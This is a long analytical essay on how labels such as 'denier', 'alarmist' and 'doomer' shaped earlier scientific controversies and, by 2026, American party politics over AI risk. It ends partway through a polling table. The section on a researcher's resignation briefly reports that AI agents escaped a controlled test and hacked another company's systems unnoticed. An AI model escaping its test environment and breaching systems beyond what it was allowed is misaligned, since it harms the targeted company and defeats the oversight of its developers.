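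The median sceptic would learn more from superforecasters changing their minds than from any other event, but would learn nothing if alignment researchers, who work on making AI follow human intentions, changed theirs. In O'Connor and Weatherall's terms, the alignment researchers' beliefs are already too far from the sceptic's for the sceptic to give their views any weight.

Either loyalty to a group or an honest judgement about who reasons well would produce this pattern. Superforecasters have records of accurate predictions, and alignment researchers have studied the systems in question. Rosenberg and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think participants took a change of mind among people they respected as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared.

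Forecasting records do not yet give either side much reason to dismiss the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament, on AI and other subjects, that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A sceptic who trusted superforecasters only because of their record would now have a reason to listen more closely to the experts, though a closer forecast about mathematics does not show that the experts are right about extinction.

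Three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Most people on both sides were satisfied. This shows that a very large disagreement about AI can persist without much hostility. But the institute had chosen participants for their willingness to cooperate, paid them and supplied moderators, so we can't infer how often hostility sustains the disagreement among people who argue on social media without pay.

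A better test would separate people's methods from their camps. Some superforecasters worry about AI, and some alignment researchers think the danger is small. Suppose a sceptic learned that a worried superforecaster and an unworried alignment researcher had each changed their minds. She should give more weight to the superforecaster if she cares about how people reason, and to the alignment researcher, who used to agree with her, if she cares about which side they are on. The same test would work on a concerned participant with the roles reversed.

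## What earlier scientific controversies show about labels

The controversies over climate change, sociobiology, vaccines and genetically modified food have lasted decades, so they may show long-term effects of labels on public argument that eight weeks of paid, moderated discussion cannot. This section compares who coined the labels in each controversy, whom the labels grouped together, what happened to the arguments and whether opinion divided by party.

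### Climate change and the word "sceptic"

In *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press*, Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren (2015) traced the phrase "greenhouse sceptic", which appeared in the United States in 1989 and then caught on mainly in Australia. They read 50 Australian newspaper articles from 1990, 1997 and 2006, when use of the phrase peaked.

At first, journalists used the label "sceptic" for other people. In 1990 these included Richard Lindzen, an American meteorologist, and John Daly, a self-taught Australian author whose book called climate scientists "False Prophets". The organisers of a science congress would not let Daly speak. A senior government scientist said, "He's not a scientist", and Daly's defenders said that well-funded researchers wanted him gagged. By 1997 some people were proudly calling themselves sceptics. By 2006 some Australian politicians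 were trying to shed the label, and some scientists wanted to stop its remaining users from claiming it. The geologist Chris Sharples preferred to call them "contrarians", because a sceptic asks for evidence before reaching a conclusion.

Critics of climate science called its forecasts "alarmist" and compared the scientists to a doomsday cult, much as some critics now describe AI safety. The other side used religious language too. In 2006 newspapers called an Australian minister who had accepted climate science "a born-again believer".

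### Sorting scientists into two camps

In 2010 an American journal published a study that tried to measure the camps in the climate debate. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010), a defence of that study, explains how the study sorted 1,372 researchers. It counted people as "convinced by the evidence" if they had signed a statement supporting action on climate change or had helped write the science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed a statement doubting human-caused warming. About 97% of the leading researchers were convinced, and only one of the top fifty was not.

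Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff, who study climate communication, objected in a letter to the journal. The paper listed "climate denier" among its key terms, which they thought moralistic and too close to "Holocaust denier". They also distinguished between sceptics and contrarians, and warned that using the terms indiscriminately and dividing everyone into two groups would polarise the debate. Anderegg, Prall and Harold replied that "denialism" was an established term in research and that they had given the groups neutral names (*Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, 2010). They said they could not have separated sceptics from contrarians without guessing at people's motives and funding, whereas anyone could check a signature.

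The reply defends the method convincingly. Only three researchers fell into both groups, two of them because they had signed a statement by mistake. But people who sign public statements usually have firm opinions, so a study of signatures will find clearer camps than a study of scientists in general. Anderegg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not draw conclusions about researchers who had signed nothing. They point to a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climate researchers blamed human activity, though that figure came from only 77 people.

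A signed statement can also stop reflecting the signer's views. One researcher complained that the study had misclassified him because of a statement he signed in 1992. His complaint was fair, even though reclassifying him would have strengthened the result by leaving no unconvinced scientist in the top fifty. Other critics called the study a "blacklist", although it printed no names and only linked to the public statements.

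### The case for and against "denier"

People who defend the word "denier" say that "sceptic" is too flattering. The National Center for Science Education, an American nonprofit that defends the teaching of climate science, makes this case in *Why Is It Called Denial?*, which uses "denial" to describe both outright rejection and unwarranted doubt. It cites the historian Spencer Weart, who argues that the evidence justified doubt until the 1980s. After that, he says, critics moved from scientific journals to legal, political and personal attacks in the popular media, and at some point stopped being sceptics. The physicist Mark Boslough and dozens of others asked the media to drop "climate skeptic" for a similar reason. The New York Times quotes his complaint that "these people do not embrace the scientific method".

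Some people who are called climate deniers don't mind the label. Lindzen has said he likes "denier" better than "skeptic", and Steve Milloy, who runs a website attacking climate science, said he was "happy to be a denier".

Others find the word offensive. The columnist Mark Steyn, quoted in NCSE's *A Very Particular Pedigree*, called it a slur that would distress anyone whose family died in the Holocaust. Cook (2011), who runs the website Skeptical Science, replies that complaining about the word can be a form of denial, because it avoids a serious discussion. That may be true of some complaints, but if it were treated as a general rule, a person wrongly called a denier would have no way to object.

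A stronger argument against the word is that people apply it inconsistently. For *Who's a Skeptic/Denier/Dissenter/Contrarian?* (2010), a Discover blogger asked journalists how they distinguished sceptics from deniers. Charles Petit said he used "skeptic" for people who sounded reasonable and "denier" for those who were angry and insulting. Bud Ward pointed out that someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still be a "denier" about the proposed remedies. Boykoff (2016), in *Consensus and Contrarianism on Climate Change*, warns that such blanket labels risk "dismissing the individual rather than the arguments".

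"Denier" is accurate for a person who knows the temperature record and rejects it without a reason, but not for someone who accepts the record and opposes a carbon tax. Most of the suggested replacements have the same problem or never caught on. The climate scientist Don Wuebbles tried "confusionist", but few others used it, according to Yale Climate Connections' *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On* (2012). "Lukewarmer", for someone who expects only mild warming, might have given moderates a name. But Making Science Public (2015), a blog on science and politics, found only 35 separate articles using the word in a search of more than five years of a large news database.

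Researchers have accepted "contrarian" more readily. An *Addendum* to a 2019 study of media coverage says the study used the word because it "is not negatively charged". However, some of the study's contrarians came from a website's database of "global warming deniers". John Fleck, one of the journalists who answered Discover, preferred to use none of the terms and describe what a person thinks.

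Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed research on climate labels in 2015 and summarised their argument in The Conversation. They think labels polarise in four ways. Insulting labels encourage stereotypes. Labels name only the extremes, whose members then become more attached to their groups. Labels make opinions seem fixed, so people ignore opponents who may have changed their minds. Labels also leave out the reasons behind an opinion, which differ between people and countries. The researchers add that no label exists for the many people who take no part in the debate. Their account is plausible, but they reviewed how others classify opinions and did not test whether labelling people makes them more extreme.

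### How the climate divide grew

Climate contrarians partly changed their arguments while people debated what to call them. *Foundations of climate change denial* describes a study of more than 255,000 documents that conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. That study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, found that the blogs' attacks on climate policy rose steadily. In the spring of 2009, when the US House of Representatives was debating a bill to limit emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that such policies would be useless or harmful. Attacks on the integrity of climate scientists also became a major theme. "Denier" poorly describes someone who argues about the costs of climate policy, and a reader who had learned to dismiss deniers would have missed this partial shift.

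American opinion split along party lines over the same period. The table uses two long-running survey series, one from Gallup and one from the Pew Research Center.

| Statement | Year | Democrats who agreed | Republicans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun (Gallup) | Late 1990s | About half | About half |
| | 2008 | About 76% | About 41% |
| Climate change is a major threat to the country (Pew) | 2013 | 58% | 22% |
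| | 2022 | 78% | 23% |

In both series, the gap widened mostly because Democrats became more concerned. Republicans' answers to Pew's question hardly changed in nine years. An explanation that covers only how Republicans came to doubt climate science therefore leaves out much of the change.

Labels probably did not start this division. Boykoff traces organised American opposition to the mid to late 1980s, when it was part of a wider campaign against environmental regulation. The opposition had money from coal and oil companies, and it gained influence when Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. "Denier" was still new enough in 2006 for an Australian columnist to protest that sceptics had "at the stroke of a pen" become deniers. By then the parties' leaders had been fighting over the Kyoto treaty for years. Merkley and Stecula (2021) suggest in *Party Cues in the News* that voters were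 reacting to such leaders. They found that American news coverage carried many messages about climate change from Democratic politicians, and that Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after these messages. The label could still have made the division harder to undo, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the politicians.

### Sociobiology and its critics

In 1975 the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, a book about the biological basis of social behaviour. It was mostly about animals, but the last chapter suggested that genes might also influence human aggression, sex roles, morality and religion. A group of Boston academics, teachers and students attacked it that November. Two of them, Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould, were Wilson's colleagues at Harvard.

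Their letter, by Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1975), in *Against “Sociobiology”*, placed Wilson in a "long parade of biological determinists". It said that earlier theories of this kind had provided a basis for American sterilisation laws and for the eugenics policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. The letter also made several scientific objections:

- Wilson wrote of genes for conformity and spite without evidence that they existed.
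- He explained existing behaviour as adaptive, but when something such as social unrest did not fit, he called it maladaptive.
- Words such as "slavery" and "caste", applied to ants, made human institutions look natural.
- Human societies can change within a few generations, which is too fast for genetic evolution, and Wilson had no evidence for the "multiplier effect" he used to explain this.
- His account of human prehistory was speculative.

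These objections would be just as strong or weak if Wilson had been a socialist. But Wilson's reply in The New York Review of Books mainly addressed the political accusation. He accused the signers of "self-righteous vigilantism" and showed that he had recently written that ant slavery offered no moral or political lesson for people. He had also warned readers against assuming that whatever is natural is right. Some of the signers had been friendly with him for years, yet he learned of the letter only three days before it appeared.

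The labels became harsher on both sides. At a scientific meeting in 1978, activists poured iced water on Wilson and chanted that he was a racist guilty of genocide. Wilson called his critics "tabula rasa Marxists", meaning Marxists who think the mind is a blank slate. His friend Bernard Davis accused Gould of "Neo-Lysenkoism", after Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose politically favoured theories held back genetics.

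The sociologist Ullica Segerstråle interviewed many of the scientists. She writes in *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means* (2000) that few people who accepted the critics' view of Wilson had read his book. She found that each side believed it was doing good science and so assumed that ideology explained the other side's mistakes.

Segerstråle thinks the scientists had a real disagreement about method. Wilson was happy to build models with hypothetical genes and leave the details for later. Many of his critics had trained in laboratories and thought scientists shouldn't discuss genes they couldn't identify. The two sides also disagreed about responsibility. Segerstråle calls scientists like Wilson "planters", who produce new knowledge and expect ordinary scientific checks to remove the errors. She calls Lewontin and Gould "weeders", who thought they had a duty to root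 out bad science before someone used it to harm people.

Segerstråle does not think either side's motives were purely scientific. Wilson hoped to base ethics on biology and provide an alternative to religion, so his critics were right that he had a moral agenda, though wrong about what it was. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to stop treating every trait as an adaptation. Gould said in 1984 that they had taken a strong stand to open the subject to scientific criticism, which suggests that the political quarrel helped them draw attention to their scientific criticism. According to Metapsychology's review of her book on the controversy, *Defenders of the Truth*, she found mostly honourable intentions on both sides.

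The scientific arguments outlived the insults. Gould and Lewontin's 1979 paper made biologists defend their habit of explaining traits as adaptations, which they had taken for granted. Later genetic research did not fully match either side's expectations. Genes influence most of the human traits that researchers have studied, but usually through very many variants with tiny effects rather than a single gene "for" a behaviour. The word "sociobiology" fell out of favour with many researchers who study human behaviour in this way, and they now call their field evolutionary psychology.

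The sociobiology dispute took place mainly among academics. Despite its political language, it did not become an issue between Republicans and Democrats, and no bill in Congress depended on the outcome. Wilson later became famous as a defender of the environment.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines both protect against viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. American health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and most states later required it for school or day care with little public argument. The HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancer, reached the market in 2006 and caused a national fight within months.

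Dan Kahan, who led the skin cream experiment, argued in the journal Science in 2013 that the difference came from how people first heard of the vaccines. Parents learned about hepatitis B vaccination from their children's doctors, and state health agencies handled the requirements. Merck, which made the HPV vaccine, got fast approval for girls only and then lobbied state legislatures to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. Parents therefore heard about it in political news stories about teenage sex, parental rights and a drug company's profits.

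An earlier experiment supports part of this explanation. For *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) gave about 1,500 American adults arguments for and against compulsory vaccination. Some participants saw the arguments attributed to invented experts, whose photographs and book titles hinted at the experts' values. Participants disagreed with one another more when the expert who seemed to share their values made the argument they already favoured, and less when that expert made the opposite argument.

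The experiment shows that a speaker's apparent values can divide people over a vaccine, but not that Merck's campaign did so. No one can test how a quieter launch in 2006 would have gone. The closest comparison is England, which offered the vaccine through schools in 2008. About 80% of the first eligible girls had all three doses, but England has a different health system and different politics. The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines also differ in more than publicity. Babies receive the hepatitis B vaccine, which makes its connection with sex easy to ignore, while children receive the HPV vaccine at about 11 or 12.

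The HPV vaccine dispute also didn't follow party lines neatly. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007, and the state's Republican legislature overturned it. Kahan's experiment grouped people by their cultural values, which are related to party affiliation but distinct from it.

Opponents are usually called "anti-vaxxers", a modern form of an old insult. Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine, complained about "anti-vacks" in 1812. The label was a poor fit for many critics of the HPV rules. For example, the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, opposed making the vaccine compulsory but not the vaccine itself.

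Agreement between the parties about vaccines has since weakened. In September 2021, the health research group KFF found that about 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received a Covid-19 vaccine. The division then spread to older vaccines. According to Pew, the share of Republicans who thought schools should require childhood vaccinations fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while Democrats' support hardly changed. The hepatitis B vaccine had avoided controversy for more than thirty years because it was introduced quietly, but in December 2025, federal advisers chosen by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., voted to stop recommending it for every newborn.

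### Distrust of modified food

Americans distrust genetically modified food about as much as any technology that scientists consider safe. In two Pew surveys published in 2015, 88% of the scientists but only 37% of the public said such food was safe to eat, a wider gap than the one on climate change. The National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones.

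Distrust of genetically modified food has little to do with party. In a 2016 Pew survey, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said modified food was worse for health than other food. In a 2016 study by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 64% of Americans opposed genetic modification, and about seven in ten of those opponents said it should be banned whatever the risks and benefits.

The most successful label in the dispute over genetically modified food was "Frankenfood", which Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined in a 1992 letter to the New York Times. The word is as loaded as "denier", but it describes the food, so a Republican and a Democrat can both refuse to buy Frankenfood without joining a faction. The labels for people, such as "Luddite" for opponents and "Monsanto shill" for supporters, never became names for political camps.

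The parties' leaders gave voters little reason to divide along party lines. Democratic and Republican administrations both supported genetic modification, and members of both parties voted for a 2016 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Many people had also given the subject little thought. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey, more than half said they knew very little or nothing about it, and a quarter had never heard of it. Their opinions might have divided quickly if a president had campaigned on the issue.

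### What went with lasting division

| Case | Labels for people | Did scientists largely agree? | Did party leaders take opposite sides? | Did the public divide by party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | "Alarmist", "sceptic", "denier" | Yes, by the 1990s | Yes | Yes, and increasingly |
| Sociobiology | "Determinist", "racist", "Marxist" | No | No | No sign of it |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | "Anti-vaxxer" | Yes | Not for decades | Little before the 2020s |
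| HPV vaccine | "Anti-vaxxer" | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Modified food | "Luddite", "shill" | Yes | No | Hardly at all |

Harsh labels and strong feelings were not enough to divide the public by party. Scientists called one another racists and Marxists over sociobiology, but most voters never took a side. People felt strongly about genetically modified food, but their views did not split along party lines. Agreement among scientists did not prevent division over climate change or win the public's trust in modified food.

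The deepest division appeared where party leaders spent years on opposite sides of a policy that was costly to a large industry and fit an older dispute about the size of government. How people first heard about an issue may also have mattered, since the HPV vaccine became a political issue before most family doctors had dealt with it. These patterns come from a handful of cases, most of them American and chosen because they are well known. They can't prove that party leaders caused the division, because politicians also follow voters.

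Labels seem most likely to cause lasting harm once a dispute has split along party lines. Listeners then infer from "denier" how someone probably votes as well as what he thinks about carbon dioxide, so agreeing with him can feel like changing parties.

### Baum's warning about superintelligence

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, warned that companies or their allies might one day use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He called scepticism "politicized" when people express it for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main example was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Fossil fuel interests later did the same with climate change.

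Baum thought the tactic could work even better for AI. Those who know most about a dangerous AI system would be the people building it, as if tobacco growers had done the research on cancer. Companies would not need to hire sceptics, since many computer scientists were already honest ones, partly because exaggerated promises had twice led to cuts in AI funding. Nobody could settle the question by experiment, since a superintelligence does not yet exist and testing one might be catastrophic. Some of the companies developing AI also ran the search engines and social networks where people got their news.

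Baum found little sign that this had happened yet. Most sceptics argued politely, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologised after publishing an article with a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He advised them to be careful about speaking where others might use their doubts for political ends, and urged everyone to analyse the question before reaching a conclusion.

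Baum's definition applies equally well to worry, so using his warning only against sceptics would be the mistake he was trying to prevent. A company that exaggerates the danger of AI to impress investors, or to win rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, is also speaking for a purpose other than understanding. Baum partly recognised this when he wrote that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature.

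Motives are also hard to observe. Baum suggested that the psychologist Steven Pinker's scepticism might serve a broader story about human progress, but admitted that he knew of no evidence about Pinker's motives. Wilson's critics were more confident that they knew his motives, but Segerstråle's interviews suggest they were mistaken.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The largest difference is that AI researchers have no settled consensus for anyone to deny. The evidence that humans are warming the planet includes long temperature records and physics that can be demonstrated in a laboratory, while the case for an AI catastrophe is still a forecast. In a 2016 survey quoted by Critch and Krueger, AI researchers in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, and those in North America within about 74 years. The median researcher put the chance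 of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% and the chance of an extremely good one at 20%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the experts in Field's more recent survey still fell into two clusters.

In the AI debate, "denier" therefore fits only people who make narrower claims that evidence contradicts. Surveys contradict, for example, both the claim that no serious scientist worries about AI and the claim that all experts expect a catastrophe. "Alarmist" has the same weakness as "denier", because nobody can yet show that the alarm is exaggerated.

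Another difference is that oil companies seldom told the public that their product might end civilisation, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have said something close to that while continuing to build AI. A speaker's alliance with the industry is therefore a weaker guide to what he will say. AI companies also employ many of the leading experts, so people cannot simply contrast the industry's scientists with independent ones, as they could with tobacco.

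Among researchers, the dispute over AI looks more like the one over sociobiology than the one over climate change. The evidence is incomplete, the models describe things nobody has observed, and each side suspects the other of hiding its politics. Some scientists, like the "planters" in the sociobiology debate, build first and expect to fix problems as they appear, while others want to stop dangerous work before it spreads. Unlike the sociobiology dispute, however, the AI dispute had billions of dollars and an election at stake by 2026.

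## How AI risk labels entered American party politics

At a hearing in May 2023, Republican and Democratic senators asked Sam Altman how the government might license powerful AI models. Neither party had a settled position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. By the end of September 2026, the president had called the danger a hoax and the Defense Department had attacked effective altruism by name. Labels previously used mostly by researchers, investors and people who post online had become part of an election campaign.

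### "AI safety" before 2026

The phrase "AI safety" became partisan before the fear of extinction did. Axios traced part of the change to "guardrails", the corrections that companies added to chatbots and image generators because retraining the underlying models would have cost too much. If a company overcorrected for all-white pictures, its image generator could draw America's founding fathers as black. Conservatives took such results as proof that AI was "woke". Elon Musk then tried to redefine "safety" as nearly the opposite, removing guardrails that limit what an AI can say, and argued that AI "should not be taught to lie". In 2024, a conservative might reasonably have thought "AI safety" meant censorship when a researcher was talking about loss of control.

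The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, claiming that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That June the Commerce Department renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. With these decisions, party leaders signaled that Republicans should be wary of regulation and the word "safety", but they gave no guidance on what to think about the risk of AI causing human extinction.

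### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on Twitter that he had resigned because he feared AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. Within three weeks people had viewed his posts 173 million times, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

The public had recent reasons to listen. Over the summer OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and neither company had noticed at first. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems. After Coxon left, Dario Amodei, the head of his former company, argued for the same idea in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development. The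 polling firm Blue Rose Research estimated that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than over the previous year.

### The "hoax" and the philosophy behind it

Shares in chip makers fell after Amodei's essay, and on 14 September Trump began to attack people who warned about AI. He told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over," and "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fear of AI to the investigation of his campaign's links with Russia and to his own impeachments. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes posts in which he added global warming to these comparisons and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He said the conspiracy pleased only China.

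The Defense Department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House account shared it. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, also wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

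Officials were already in a dispute with Anthropic, the company they associated with the movement. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked its "defective altruism". David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, had spent several years attacking what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that a network of donors and organisations promotes fear of AI to bring about global governance of it, which he described as "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions".

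Johnston tried to find out who was spreading these attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, then sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, which tests AI systems, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, political groups funded by the AI industry, and people close to them.

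Johnston favours regulation. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because Coxon was widely discussed that week and longtime critics of AI safety had a new reason to mention it. Johnston also found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype. His categories mix labels such as "doomer cult" with arguments that a lawmaker could check, such as those about whether liability law covers an AI agent that hacks a company.

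### The memo about Dario Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo began to circulate in the White House, written by one of Trump's political advisers who did not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that its followers put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser named Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work. The memo presented these family ties as evidence under the heading "The Anthropic knot". It also mentioned veganism, abortion and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not connect Amodei to any of them.

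Amodei has repeatedly told interviewers that he does not belong to the effective altruism movement. His sister said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

The memo and the denials are partly about different things. Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, so the network the adviser described was real. But someone can hire from a movement, take its money and marry into it without sharing its philosophy. Amodei also did not found the movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities.

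The label also didn't fit everyone who was issuing warnings. Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who each run a leading AI company, had asked for slower development too, and none of them speaks for effective altruism. Trump would still have had to answer them if effective altruists had said nothing that September.

One source told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". A senior official had earlier advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Neither remark was about whether AI agents can escape human control.

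### The administration's reasons

Trump's main argument was that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. This argument should be considered separately from the word "hoax", because someone can think AI is dangerous and still think it would be more dangerous in Chinese hands. The dispute is then about whether China would also agree to slow down, and whether anyone could verify that it had. Trump's administration did not try to find out, because he quickly rejected an international slowdown.

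The Trump administration also had a strong economic interest in reassuring people about AI, just as Anthropic's donors had an interest in warning them. Spending on data centers was supporting growth, and shares in AI companies had lifted the stock market. Forlini reports that the administration feared a slowdown could bring the market down.

Sacks suggested that companies like Anthropic talk about safety so that any resulting rules will hurt their competitors. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism, but he replies that the accusers are also running a funded campaign. Readers can check Sacks's claim by asking whom a proposed rule would burden. A rule that applied only to the few companies training the largest models would do little to help any of them get rid of smaller rivals.

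Effective altruism was a convenient political target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents were left-leaning, about 69% were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. This is an inference about motive, but it fits with officials having said more about the movement's values than about evidence on AI.

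### Critics on the left

Many people who dislike effective altruism want more regulation of AI. Futrelle writes in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, that the movement began by refining the logic of charitable giving, then turned into "something considerably stranger". He considers its other excesses far worse than its worry about AI. Yet he also calls sceptics "AI risk deniers" and demands aggressive regulation. He mocks both Trump and the effective altruists in the same article, and regards Sacks's theory about the effective altruists as a conspiracy theory.

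Curi and Caputo also quote an unnamed Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company and called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous" and its claims about AI safety "bullshit". The donor agreed with Sacks about effective altruism despite belonging to the other party, while Futrelle disliked effective altruists but agreed with them that AI is dangerous. A voter who knew only that someone was "against effective altruism" could not have guessed that person's party or position on AI.

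### An accord and a new name for AI

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump met the heads of AI companies in Washington and announced that several of them had accepted a set of safety principles. The companies promised to allow independent audits, but the accord was voluntary and set no penalty for breaking it. Trump said AI companies should "self-regulate". Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump's policy was less dismissive than his language, since a president who thought the risk was entirely invented would have had little reason to ask for safety teams or outside auditors.

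Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

Researchers have used "superintelligence" for decades to mean a system far more capable than any human. Under the order, an agency would use nearly the same word for software that sorts its mail. Anyone warning about superintelligence in the researchers' sense must now explain that the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, not from everything the government calls by that name. The new term could also make AI sound more impressive or more frightening, but nobody appears to have tested which. The term has had little chance to affect public opinion so far. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), by Navigator Research, found that 59% of Americans had heard little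 or nothing about the summit and the order.

### How party cues work

A party cue is a signal of where a political party or its leaders stand, which supporters may follow when forming opinions. "Hoax" was a cue from the leader of one party. "Americanism, not effective altruism" was also a cue, because Republicans could tell from it which side was theirs even though it contained no claim about AI.

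In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong such cues can be. He asked liberal and conservative students to judge a proposed welfare programme. Some read about a generous one that paid a family with one child about $800 a month, and others about a harsh one that paid about $250. When Cohen did not mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When he told students which party supported the programme, they mostly followed their own party. Liberals backed the harsh programme if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives backed the generous one if they thought Republicans did.

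Students followed their party even when they had thought carefully about the proposal. In the last of the four studies, Cohen found that the party cue changed what students assumed the programme would do and which moral values they thought it expressed. They also denied that the cue had influenced them, though they expected it to influence others, especially their opponents. Party cues could affect opinions about AI in a similar way. A Republican might see a law requiring safety tests as ordinary caution if Trump proposed it and as a globalist power grab if Amodei did, and in either case sincerely believe that he had judged it on its merits.

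Later experiments suggest that party cues are weaker when people know more. John Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, gave participants fuller descriptions of health policies along with the parties' positions. The content of the policies affected their opinions at least as much as the cues did. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could attribute either a liberal or a conservative position to Trump because he had taken both on many issues. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held, and those who knew least about politics moved most. Most voters know very little about AI policy, which should make them more responsive to such cues.

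Cues from politicians can also push people away from a position. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson found that people moved away from the other party's leader's position more than they moved towards their own leader's. The same may have happened with climate change, since Republicans tended to grow more sceptical after hearing from Democratic politicians. Trump's enthusiasm for AI could therefore make Democrats more worried about it even if it doesn't reassure any Republicans.

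Arguments can still persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested this with 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 messages that contained arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position often influenced participants more than the message did, but the message was about as persuasive whether or not they knew that position. If this holds for AI, a Republican who hears Trump's "hoax" remark and then a good argument about loss of control should end up more worried than one who hears only the remark.

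None of these experiments was about AI. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that attributes a warning about AI catastrophe to one party, or its dismissal to Trump, and measures how supporters respond. An inexpensive test could give participants the same account of an escaped AI agent, followed by a denial from Trump, a denial from an unknown engineer or no denial. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence about whether voters followed Trump comes from opinion polls, which can show when views changed but rarely show why they did.

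### A gap that came before the campaign

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally worried at the time, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which was published with newer figures on 15 September 2026.

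| Concerned that AI could end humanity | 2023 | Report of 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
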